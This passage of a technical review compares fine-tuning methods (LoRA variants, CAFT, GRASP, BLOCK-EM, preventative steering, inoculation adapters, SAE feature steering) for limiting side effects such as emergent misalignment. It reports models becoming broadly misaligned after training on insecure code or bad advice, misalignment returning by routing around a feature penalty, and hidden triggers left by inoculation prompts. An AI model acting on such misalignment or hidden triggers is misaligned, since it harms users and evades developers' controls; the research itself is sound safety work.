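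With this method, the model still lost half its score on NQ Open, the dataset the sample came from, while its TriviaQA score barely changed. If distance from the sample were the main problem, TriviaQA should have dropped more. Both tests require an exact match, so a correct answer in the wrong form counts as wrong. Training on worked maths solutions may have changed how the model phrases its answers to NQ Open questions, which would also be a side effect, but a different one from forgetting the facts.

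LoRA-Null's advantage over a random frozen $A$ doesn't hold everywhere. After Llama 3 8B had learned to code, the random version scored 15.9 on NQ Open, while LoRA-Null with a frozen $A$ scored at most 13.7. But the random version had learned less, solving about 41% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 47% for LoRA-Null.

Xiong and Xie (2025) found larger failures in an outside test, reported in *OPLoRA*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on common-sense questions and then tested the models on coding. LLaMA-2 solved 20.2% of the problems after plain LoRA and 9.8% after LoRA-Null. Qwen2.5 solved 58.6% and 19.8%, respectively. On maths and reading tests, LoRA-Null and LoRA scored within about one point of each other.

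This pattern would be expected if the sample contained factual questions and no code. Directions with almost no activation on history questions can be important for Python, and LoRA-Null places the adapter on exactly those directions. But Xiong and Xie were testing a competitor to their own method. Two other LoRA variants also scored only 0.6% and 2.6% on the same coding test with Qwen2.5, so the test may be unusually sensitive to how a model formats its output.

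### Avoiding the strongest directions of the weights

A sample of text has to leave something out, so some methods take the directions to protect from the weights instead. Xiong and Xie argue that a matrix's largest singular values carry its most important knowledge. Their method, OPLoRA, takes the $k$ strongest input directions $V_k$ and output directions $U_k$ of $W$ and projects both sides of the adapter:

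$$\Delta W = (I-U_kU_k^\top)\,BA\,(I-V_kV_k^\top)$$

The right-hand projection gives $\Delta W v_i=0$ for each protected input direction, and the left-hand one gives $\Delta W^\top u_i=0$ for each protected output direction. The new matrix therefore keeps the original's $k$ largest singular values and their singular vectors exactly.

This guarantee applies to the matrix, and we can infer little from it about behaviour. A real input has components along many directions, and the adapter can still act on the components outside $V_k$. In LLaMA-2-7B, the larger setting protects 128 of 4,096 directions. OPLoRA also doesn't rule out intruder dimensions. The protected directions remain singular vectors, but the update can add a new singular vector with a larger singular value than theirs.

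The measured gains are mostly small. After common-sense training, LLaMA-2 with 128 protected directions scored 29.9 on maths, 20.4 on coding and 43.6 on reading, compared with 29.1, 20.2 and 43.1 for LoRA. With 16 protected directions, all three scores are identical to LoRA's, which could be a copying error. The largest gain came after maths training, when accuracy on easy science questions was 67.3%, compared with 62.2% for LoRA. But MiLoRA, which starts the adapter in the weaker directions without keeping it there, reached 67.1%. The paper doesn't list the original models' scores on these tests, so total forgetting is unknown. Training took about 19% longer than with LoRA.

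*Null-LoRA* (2025) uses only the directions that a weight matrix $W$ maps to zero. In BLIP, a model for images and text, these make up about 5% of the dimensions in an average linear layer. The method builds frozen parts of the adapter from these directions to avoid overwriting the model's existing knowledge. But inputs may still have components along these directions. Suppose $W$ uses only the first of two input numbers, and an input to be preserved is (1, 1). An adapter that uses the second number changes the layer's output on that input, even though $W$'s own contribution stays the same.

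O-LoRA, a method for learning several tasks in sequence, penalises overlap between the directions of a new adapter and those of earlier ones. It has the same weakness, because adapters that read along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet the input (1, 1) triggers both. The penalty may also change less than it seems to. Zhu and colleagues found that read directions can stay close to their random starting values, and such directions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Protecting an earlier task requires knowing its inputs, and its adapter's read directions are a poor substitute.

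### Letting features decide when an adapter acts

All the methods so far use fixed linear read directions. In the earlier example, harmless Python triggered half of the response that an adapter with such a direction had learned for insecure Python. A gate can avoid this by switching the adapter off entirely on harmless Python.

In *Steering-Conditioned LoRA via Sparse Autoencoders*, Ferreira, Silva and Galvão Filho use SAE features to control such gates. They train SAEs on the original model's activations, then freeze the SAEs. The active features determine which of several specialised adapters act on each token, and with what effective rank. An SAE sets most features to exactly zero, so it can separate inputs that partly trigger the same linear read direction. If the SAE had a reliable feature for security flaws, a gate that depended on it would stay closed on harmless Python.

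The tests covered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in five domains. Compared with the original models, average scores rose by 0.016 to 0.052 for following instructions and by 0.017 to 0.023 for general knowledge. On harder reasoning tests, the larger models gained almost nothing or got worse. When the models learned the domains one after another, forgetting was moderately lower, by 13.1%, or by 38.3% when broad instruction data came before the narrower domains.

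Replacing, randomising, shuffling or inverting the SAE signal lowered scores in the target domains by 33.6% to 65.6%, while removing the variable rank but keeping the SAE routing lowered them by only 11.8%. These results show that the method depends on its gates, but not that SAE features are a good signal for them, because a system that has learned to rely on any signal will usually fail when that signal is scrambled. A stronger test of SAE features would be to train the same gates on ordinary activations and compare forgetting.

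FiLoRA also has gates, but they respond to the user's instruction instead of the input. Chung and colleagues divide the adapter into groups for kinds of evidence, such as the meaning of a text, visual appearance, sound and background. An instruction such as "ignore the visual style" sets a number between 0 and 1 for each group:

$$W' = W+\sum_g g_g(I)\,B_gA_g$$

Here $I$ is the instruction and $g_g(I)$ is the gate for group $g$. The researchers chose the groups in advance and did not derive them from features measured inside the model. Training makes a group depend on visual appearance. When an instruction emphasises a misleading cue, such as the colour of a film poster, the training target is the label this cue suggests, and an optional loss term pushes the matching gates up or down. At test time, the correct answer is always the original label.

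Chung and colleagues report that instructions shift which evidence the model relies on in the intended direction. This gives control over a known set of alternatives but doesn't limit side effects that nobody assigned to a group. The gates are also the same for every input with a given instruction, so they can't keep the adapter from responding to unrelated content.

A training method can also choose among an adapter's directions by how useful they are. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Directions Matter*, give each rank-one part of an adapter a learned weight between 0 and 1. They keep the parts that help predict the training labels, and they also coordinate the updates of neighbouring layers. With RoBERTa-base, this raised the average score on GLUE from 85.1 to 86.5. Their main results cover only tasks the models were trained on, so they don't show whether other behaviour changed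 less.

A filter that keeps directions useful for predicting the training labels would also keep a direction for general harmfulness if it helped to predict bad training answers. To remove that direction, the filter would need examples of behaviour that should stay the same.

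## Can unwanted features be held still during training?

Another group of methods lets the adapter read and write in any direction but intervenes on the unwanted feature during training. A developer can delete the feature from the activations, penalise any increase in it, or add it artificially so that strengthening it does less to lower the loss. These interventions end with training, so the finished model runs without them.

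### Deleting a concept from the activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes the feature. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, and subtract the original model's activations from the copy's on the same text.
2. Look for candidate directions in these differences, using either PCA or an SAE.
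3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each candidate most, and keep the candidates that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Train again from the original model, projecting the chosen directions out of the residual stream at a few layers.

With $Q$ now spanning the chosen directions instead of protected inputs, the projection replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h - QQ^\top h$$

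The projection also acts on the gradient that flows back from later layers, so an adapter in an earlier layer can't lower the loss by writing along these directions. CAFT removes the directions at the chosen layers no matter what produced them, which a limit on where an adapter may write would not do. Layers after the last projection can still rebuild them.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports CAFT's results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to write insecure code. Before this training, the model already wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time.

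| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on held-out tasks | Share of the task gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% | 100% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% | 83% |
| CAFT with an SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% | 88% |

In this table, the PCA version of CAFT reduced misalignment eightfold and the SAE version by only 40%, compared with the reduction of about tenfold that CAFT is known for. Models trained with either version also learned less of the task. PCA may remove more of both the misalignment and the task learning because its directions come directly from the change that fine-tuning made, and that change includes the task.

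Tests like this one make any method that suppresses learning in general look better than it is, since a model that learns nothing doesn't become misaligned. Riché and colleagues therefore built nine set-ups in which the training data contain a wanted and an unwanted trait, both of which would normally spread to other topics. In one, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. The goal was for the model to learn to answer everything in French without becoming broadly misaligned.

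Averaged over the nine set-ups, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction. The confidence intervals are wide, and this was not an exact replication. Riché and colleagues took CAFT's directions from a separate adapter trained on the unwanted trait alone. If the judge model found no relevant direction in a layer, they left that layer untouched.

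Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace is the extreme case of the same trade-off. It prevented misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning the intended bad advice.

### Blocking the change and keeping the feature

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that CAFT removes too much. The original model may need a concept such as malicious intent to do the task well, so they would keep the concept and prevent only new reliance on it. Their method, GRASP, also starts with an ordinary fine-tune. For each adapted matrix, it takes the strongest pair of singular vectors of the trained update, $u$ on the output side and $v$ on the input side. It then discards the adapter and trains a new one, changing each gradient $G$ to

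$$G - (u^\top G\, v)\,uv^\top$$

After three passes through the insecure-code data, the model trained with GRASP gave no misaligned answers and wrote insecure code in 92.3% of the held-out tasks. GRASP kept 97% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, more than either version of CAFT.

This seems to contradict Nadaf, who found that removing the persona directions from the gradient changed nothing. The results most likely differ because GRASP takes its directions from what an adapter learned, while Nadaf's directions described how a persona appears in the activations. The two experiments also used different models and data.

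GRASP works surprisingly well for a method that blocks only one combination of reading and writing per matrix. It still allows updates that write along $u$ but read along a direction perpendicular to $v$, and training examples contain many such directions. The paper's theorem shows that the blocked combination captures the unwanted part of the gradient if every example pushes that part in the same direction, and much more strongly than it pushes the task. The theorem doesn't show that real data meet these conditions.

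Results on other data are less clear. After training on bad medical advice, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 2.7% misaligned answers with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.5% with GRASP, and 1.3% when the researchers deleted GRASP's directions from the activations, as CAFT would. Deleting them also made the model follow the medical task better than ordinary fine-tuning did (2.85 against 2.28 on a five-point scale), so deleting a feature does not always reduce task performance.

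They also tested an ordinary spurious cue by training the same model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts, and then asking it about healthcare, immigration and gun control. The probability of a right-leaning answer rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. Deleting the directions from the activations barely helped, with a probability of 0.459.

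The model trained with GRASP also gave better financial advice than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 against 0.77. But the original model scored 1.69, so fine-tuning had made the advice worse. Training less might therefore have improved both measures, and the experiment has no control for that.

### Penalising features that cause misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, add a penalty to the training loss rather than editing the activations. To find the features to penalise, they first fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it is broadly misaligned. They then compare it with the original model, using an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32.

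1. **Find what moved.** They run both models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and keep the 250 features whose average activity rose most and the 250 whose activity fell most.
2. **Find what matters.** They steer the original model with each feature to see whether this induces misalignment, and steer the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether this repairs it. About 80 features remain.
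3. **Compare at equal quality.** They try each remaining feature at a range of strengths, discard strengths that make more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the 20 features with the largest effects.

During the real fine-tuning run, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text. Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^{base}$ its activity in the frozen copy. The penalty, averaged over the tokens of the training answers, is

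$$\mathcal L_{block}=\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\;z_k-z_k^{base})^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\;z_k^{base}-z_k)^2$$

where $K^+$ contains the features that rose in the misaligned model and $K^-$ those that fell. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\mathcal L_{block}$. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activity of 2 in the original model, raising it to 3 adds 1 to the penalty, and lowering it to 1 costs nothing. The penalty is one-sided, so the model remains free to move these features away from misalignment.

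After ordinary fine-tuning on the financial data, 40% of answers to 29 separate test prompts were misaligned. Misalignment fell to 21% at $\lambda=1{,}000$ and to 2.8% at $\lambda=100{,}000$, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a better trade-off, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then reused the 20 features from the financial data while training on other subjects, including code with planted vulnerabilities. Averaged over six domains at $\lambda=13{,}000$, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14% of its original value. Since the narrow task was usually to give bad advice, keeping it while removing broad misalignment is a demanding test. (A set of 42 features did even better, but the paper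 gives conflicting figures for it. The gain in task performance is 40.37% in the text and 24.65% in a caption.)

The choice of features matters. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had moved most helped only partly. Vetter and colleagues similarly found that the size of a shift in persona features did not predict its effect on behaviour. Assigning features to $K^+$ and $K^-$ at random also weakened the method. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 features, but penalising only the three added just before that point did little, so there was no single misalignment feature to block.

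They also compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives, trying each at several strengths:

- KL regularisation, which penalises any change in the model's output probabilities
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model to misbehave during training and then drops the instruction
- preventative steering
- steering the finished model

At similar task performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of the rival methods. Its developers ran these comparisons themselves, and a rival method's result depends heavily on how well it is tuned.

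### How the blocked behaviour comes back

All of these BLOCK-EM results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two passes at $\lambda=3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned, even though the penalty term stayed near zero throughout.

They considered three explanations. The SAE features might have changed their meaning, the later layers might have learned to produce misalignment without the blocked features, or the model might have learned to use other directions at layer 20 that have the same effect.

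They think a change of meaning is unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed the model's activations well. That is weak evidence, since later layers could use a feature differently even when reconstruction is good.

The evidence against the later layers being the cause is stronger. Misalignment returned even when those layers were frozen. In another test, the researchers replaced each generated token's layer-20 activation with the original model's and left the changes to the later layers in place. Misalignment fell to 0%, so those layers can't produce it on their own.

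That leaves other directions at or before layer 20. The researchers repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned and found 20 features that could still induce and repair it. These features had an average score of 14%, compared with 24% for the original set. Adding features from this search to the penalty kept misalignment lower during long training but did not stop it from returning.

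Training can get around the penalty. Suppose later layers read harmful intent along $(1,0)$, while the SAE encoder measures the blocked feature along $(0.8,0.6)$. Adding $(0.6,-0.8)$ to the activations leaves the measured feature unchanged, because $0.8\times0.6-0.6\times0.8=0$, but raises the harmful-intent readout by 0.6. The penalty stays at zero, and the change still lowers the training loss.

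The penalty covers only the answers in the training data, so a near-zero penalty doesn't show that the features stayed down on the test questions. The paper does not rule out that they may have risen there.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also saw misalignment return, using a different method. They computed an unwanted direction from answers that a judge model had labelled as aligned or misaligned, and removed it from the gradient. After one pass, 0.6% of answers were misaligned, but after two passes the rate was 3.3%, close to the 4.0% without protection. Performance on the insecure-code task rose from 78.8% to 93.6% between the first and second passes, so the low rate after one pass may partly reflect how little the model had learned. GRASP's own directions kept working for three passes, longer than the other methods here, though only on this dataset.

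### Supplying the unwanted direction

*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventative steering, which adds the unwanted direction to the activations during training so that the adapter doesn't need to produce it. The aim is to remove the pressure to learn the trait, whereas a penalty opposes that pressure but leaves it in place.

To obtain the direction, a researcher has the model answer the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, averages the activations over each set of answers, and subtracts:

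$$e = \bar h_{evil}-\bar h_{helpful}$$

During training, the activation $h$ at one layer becomes $h+\alpha e$. At deployment, the added vector is gone.

A model reduced to a single number shows why this works. Let the harmful readout be $w+p$, where $w$ comes from the trained weights and $p$ from the added vector. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to predict when the readout is 1. Training then moves $w$ towards $1-p$. Without steering, $w$ becomes 1 and the finished model is harmful. With $p=1$, the vector already brings the readout to 1, so $w$ stays at 0. With $p=3$, $w$ falls to $-2$ to offset the excess, so the finished model leans away from the trait.

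The same formula suggests that harmless data could cause a problem. If the best readout is 0, training moves $w$ towards $-p$, so the model learns to cancel a vector that won't be there later.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with four narrow datasets. They compared it with their own method, which adds ordinary chat data equal to 5% of the original training set and doesn't intervene on the activations. They chose chat examples that an aligned model predicts much better than deliberately misaligned models do, and excluded refusals.

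| Training data | Broad misalignment: ordinary | Broad: steering | Broad: mixed data | Narrow bad answers: ordinary | Narrow: steering | Narrow: mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 21.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 29.7% | 52.4% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% |

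Steering reduced broad misalignment by 96.6% on average. It also kept the model from learning most of the bad legal and security advice, but had little effect on how well it learned to write insecure code. That makes sense if an "evil" vector already supplies much of what the model needs to give bad advice, but little of what it needs to write insecure code.

The mixed data reduced misalignment by 94.3% and left the narrow behaviour intact, which weakens the case that controlling features works better than improving the data. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern holds across all four datasets.

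Steering appears to have a mild effect on general ability in ordinary fine-tuning. It reduced incoherent answers to general questions from 11–23% to 2–6%. The model still learned algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, and its accuracy on reading questions in Faroese was 48.8% with steering and 41.6% without. KL regularisation kept the swapped-operator scores at 1% or below because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training examples themselves, where it directly hinders learning the task. They describe the steering results as consistent with those in *Persona Vectors*. However, learning a new task differs from retaining old knowledge, and they tested few abilities of either kind.

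Preventative steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems normally raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a weak evil vector, accuracy ended at 66.0%, and with a vector five times as strong, it fell to 38.3%. The model learns from its own attempts, so a vector that makes those attempts worse also worsens the training data. The weights may also have learned to cancel the vector, as in the one-number example.

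#### From prompts to adapters

Inoculation prompting uses training prompts that ask for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and users can write similar words later. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that misalignment can remain hidden until a prompt resembling the training context brings it out. It also cites a small experiment in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment also triggered it most strongly when the researcher reused them after training.

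Riché and colleagues supply the trait with a frozen LoRA adapter instead. They train this "inoculation adapter" on the unwanted trait alone, using unrelated conversations. They keep it attached while they train a new adapter on the real task, then discard it. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the inoculation adapter's effect depends on the trait it carries.

An adapter can also provide a skill that no prompt can elicit. In one experiment, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a letter-shifting cipher, and wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt failed because the model couldn't follow an instruction to use a cipher it didn't know. With the adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word in training.

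The basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly on average but kept less of the wanted one than preventative steering did. Versions with trained gates, which weaken the inoculation adapter on some tokens, kept more of the wanted trait. The most permissive gated version left some hidden triggers, though they were weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

### What a developer has to know first

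| Method | Needed beforehand | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| CAFT | An ordinary fine-tune on the task and a description of the unwanted concept | Reading examples to choose directions, then a second training run |
| GRASP | An ordinary fine-tune on the task | A second training run |
| BLOCK-EM | A misaligned model, an SAE, and prompts that reveal the misalignment | Roughly 150,000 test answers, then a pass through the original model at every training step |
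| Preventative steering | A prompt that brings out the unwanted trait | Less than one GPU-hour to compute the vector, for the models that Kaczér and colleagues tested |

The BLOCK-EM figure is an estimate that assumes one answer per prompt. Testing 500 features in two models on 44 prompts takes 44,000 answers, and testing 80 features at 15 strengths takes another 105,600. Developers who use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can skip these tests because Ustaomeroglu and Qu published their feature lists.

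Features found with financial advice also worked in other domains, so a developer may not need a misaligned model for every new dataset. But a direction found with a different dataset can backfire, so developers should test it before relying on it. This happened when Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from a finished model trained on medical advice.

Preventative steering needs the least preparation, but it depends on the trait being easy to elicit. Riché and colleagues chose three traits because prompts elicit them poorly. The standard procedure for computing the vector rejected every pair of answers for these traits, so the researchers had to relax its filter. Steering then worked in two of the three set-ups.

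It is unclear whether preventative steering would keep working with longer training. In the one-number example it would, because once the vector supplies the harmfulness needed to fit the data, the model can't reduce the loss by becoming more harmful. Real examples differ in how much harmfulness is needed to fit them, and one fixed vector can't match them all, so training would still push the model somewhat towards harm. Riché and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data, and BLOCK-EM also still seemed to work after one pass.

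All of these methods except GRASP require the developer to know what the side effect is. Emergent misalignment came as a surprise, and a developer can't describe, elicit or label a side effect that nobody has noticed. GRASP avoids this by blocking whatever dominates the update, but the dominant change may be the one the developer wants. In the dataset of reckless sports advice, every answer is in French, so French could satisfy the theorem's conditions as well as recklessness does. Someone would still have to inspect the direction and decide whether to block it.

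## Why do edits made in terms of features still damage other abilities?

Developers need to know what a direction stands for to decide whether to block it. SAE features come with labels, so a developer can leave the weights alone and turn labelled features up or down, knowing every write direction in advance. These edits can still damage other abilities because the write directions overlap with other features and the SAE dictionary has faults.

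### Training a model to adjust its own features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, built an adapter of this kind, which they call FSRL (feature steering with reinforcement learning). They froze the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, along with Google's published SAEs for them. They trained only one new layer, which reads the activation $x$ at layer 12 and outputs an adjustment for every SAE feature:

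$$v=\psi(W_a x+b_a)$$

The function $\psi$ sets small values to zero. The adjustments are added to the feature activities $f$, and the SAE decodes the result:

$$x' = \text{Dec}(\text{ReLU}(f+v)) + \big(x-\text{Dec}(f)\big)$$

ReLU sets negative activities to zero. The last term adds back the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct, so the activation stays the same when $v=0$. On average, the adapter adjusted 95 of about 65,000 features in the smaller model and 58 of about 16,000 in the larger one.

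Ferrao and colleagues show that this is closely related to LoRA. Leaving aside constant terms and the clipping at zero (which their proof also omits), the change for a given input is

$$\sum_{i\,\text{adjusted}} d_i\,(a_i\cdot x)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is a row of $W_a$. This is the LoRA formula with SAE directions as the write directions. Its rank is at most the number of adjusted features, but a different set of them can be active for each input. The adapter is also much bigger than its rank suggests. It has a read direction for every entry in the dictionary, which comes to about 150 million trained weights in the 2B model. A rank-95 LoRA adapter on one square matrix of the same width would have about 440,000.

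So the earlier arguments about overlapping write directions and overly broad read directions apply here too.

### Better preference scores and broken text

The training data were pairs of answers, one of which was marked as better. Despite the name FSRL, the model does not learn by trial and error here. The training method, SimPO, uses the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_{better}-\ell_{worse})-\gamma\big)$$

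where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function and each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to an answer. With the settings used here, $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=5$, a model that rated both answers equally would have a loss of about 5.0.

The table shows this loss, the score on GSM8K (grade-school maths), and how often a judge model chose the model's chat answers over a reference model's. The "no style" adapters are explained below.

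| Model | Version | Preference loss | Maths | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 6.99 | 53.15% | 8.48% |
| | FSRL | 2.58 | 7.05% | 0.98% |
| | FSRL, no style | 3.90 | 1.97% | 2.93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | – | 75.73% | 34.71% |
| | FSRL | 2.46 | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| | FSRL, no style | 2.62 | 18.57% | 5.57% |

In the 9B model, FSRL reached a lower preference loss than full fine-tuning, but the model then got every maths problem wrong. In the 2B model, full fine-tuning reduced the maths score to 4.40%, so working through SAE features preserved very little maths ability.

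A score of exactly zero suggests that the test may have rejected the answers because of their form. The general-knowledge scores also support this explanation. On MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, the original 9B model scored only 33.86%, while Meng, Xia and Chen report 72.7% for the same model in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*. FSRL also raised the MMLU score to 43.69%, and full fine-tuning raised it to 58.24%. Training on preferences between chat answers is unlikely to teach a model that much, so the test probably measured, in part, whether the model answered in the expected form.

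Format can't be the whole explanation for the maths result, though. The original model scored 75.73% on the same test, and the chat win rate collapsed as well. In the printed samples, the adapted 2B model runs its words together, mixes in Korean and Japanese characters, and lists performers who don't seem to exist. A model in that state can't write out a worked solution. The model was damaged, but we can't tell from the zero score whether it lost its ability to do arithmetic or only its ability to write.

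SimPO doesn't necessarily lower maths scores. When Meng and colleagues fully fine-tuned the 9B model with SimPO on a different version of the preference data, its maths score rose from 87.4% to 88.0%.

### What removing the style features restored

Ferrao and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that SimPO doesn't penalize moving away from the original model, so the adapter can push features to extreme values. The other is that the features it pushes are entangled with features the model uses for other tasks.

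A language model sorted the features by label. "Style" features concern things like punctuation and formatting, while "alignment" features concern things like honesty and harm. The adapter had mostly learned to change how answers look. Switching off its changes to style features raised the preference loss far more per feature than switching off its changes to alignment features, by a ratio of about 37 in the 2B model and 5 in the 9B model.

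In the 2B model, the same three features were adjusted most strongly for questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and 1920s music. These features were labelled as legal terminology, the start of a document and mathematical notation. This resembles the shift that Minder and colleagues found on every prompt after narrow fine-tuning, although the preference data here were varied.

The researchers then trained new adapters that could not adjust style features. In the 9B model, this restored about a quarter of the original maths score and a sixth of the chat win rate. In the 2B model, the maths score fell further, though the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.10 to 60.13.

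They attribute the difference to entanglement. On maths problems, style features account for 45.8% of all SAE feature activity in the 2B model and 15.8% in the 9B model, which they take to mean that style is mixed up with everything else in the smaller model. But in random samples of 300 features from each model, the classifier also labelled more features as style in the 2B model (74) than in the 9B model (28). Dividing the share of activity by the share of features gives about 1.9 for the 2B model and 1.7 for the 9B model, so the typical style feature is about equally active in both. The classifier also missed 44 of the 67 style features that a person found in the 9B sample. The "no style" adapter for that model could therefore still use most of them, which may be why so little came back.

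An earlier version of the 2B adapter is harder to explain by entanglement. It reached nearly the same preference loss as the final version (2.60 against 2.58) and kept a maths score of 44.05%, even though it adjusted an average of 360 features per input, compared with 95 in the final version. It also used a different SAE and allowed feature activities to go below zero, and the paper does not test the effects of these two changes separately. Adjusting fewer features makes the final version's edits easier to interpret, but they did much more damage.

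### Faults in the dictionary

The choice of SAE could matter this much because a dictionary is an imperfect description of the activations, and many other descriptions are possible.

A dictionary often splits one property across several entries. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 6 SAE features in Gemma models and 12 in Llama 3.1 8B to change whether a model treats the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. Editing only one of those features could leave the property largely in place. Wider dictionaries should make this worse, and the adapter that Wang, Ma and colleagues started from SAE features did do worse with a wider SAE. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared four dictionary sizes for Gemma-2 2B and reports that features break up into finer ones as the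 dictionary grows. Its evidence, that active features sit at similar places in the list at every size, is weak because the order of an SAE's entries is arbitrary.

In **absorption**, a general feature can fail to fire because a more specific feature already encodes the same information. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself, each with strength 1. Using a separate entry for each direction adds $1+1=2$ to the sparsity penalty, while a single entry along their sum adds only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The SAE therefore learns the combined entry, and the "starts with S" feature does not fire on "short". Its label still looks right because it fires on most other words that start with S. An edit that deletes the general feature would miss "short", and an edit to the "short" feature would also remove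 information about the word's spelling.

**Reconstruction error.** An SAE leaves part of every activation unexplained. An edit that replaces the activation with its reconstruction loses this part, even if it changes no feature. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder experiment, the unexplained part mattered slightly more to the chat model's output than what the dictionary had learned. Methods like FSRL add this part back, but then the edit cannot change anything stored there.

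SAE directions also overlap, since they are not at right angles to each other. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer moved. In GPT-2 small, features with close neighbours in the dictionary disturbed more of the later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was how strongly a feature's direction directly affects the output tokens. In Pythia, geometry alone predicted almost nothing. Overlap is therefore one cause of side effects, but its importance varies between models.

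Even a fixed dictionary doesn't determine how active each feature is. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects and copied the activities of the relevant group of features from one sentence to the other, to test whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". With activities from the SAE's own encoder, the model switched to the other sentence's answer in 175 of 304 cases. They then calculated new activities that used only the same active features and reconstructed the activation at least as well. When they rescaled the new edits to the same overall size as the originals, 11 of the 175 switches disappeared and one new one appeared. When they instead matched how far each edit moved the model's output probabilities, the two kinds of edit gave the same answer in all 304 cases. The two sets of activities differed mostly in the strength of their effect,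 so comparing the side effects of two edits at the same nominal strength can be misleading.

### Steering and erasing with SAE features

In early work on steering, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. According to Duan's summary, safety improved but unrelated abilities got worse. O'Brien's approach is a baseline for newer methods such as *REINS* (2026), which was also compared with steering random SAE features. That control is useful because steering strongly in almost any direction changes how often a model refuses.

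AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, concluded that even simple baselines steer better than SAE features, and that asking for the concept in the prompt works much better than either SAEs or LoRA. A judge model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the target concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall.

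Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly to blame. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. This brought SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B close to LoRA, though still behind prompting. The gain shows that picking the right feature matters a lot. But they kept only the 50 best matches, after discarding features that seemed unlikely to steer well. The result therefore holds for concepts the dictionary happens to cover, which may not include the behaviour a developer wants to change. AxBench would also fail to detect that a model had become worse at maths if its answers were still fluent and on-topic.

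Editing features looks better than editing single neurons. Chen and colleagues deleted the most active SAE feature for a fact and found that the probability of the right answer dropped by about 60%, roughly three times as much as when they deleted the most active neuron. They also built a method for erasing private facts by editing features, and report that it erased more of them than neuron editing did and damaged general ability less. But single neurons are a weak baseline, because each one takes part in representing many unrelated facts.

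### Interference between unrelated features

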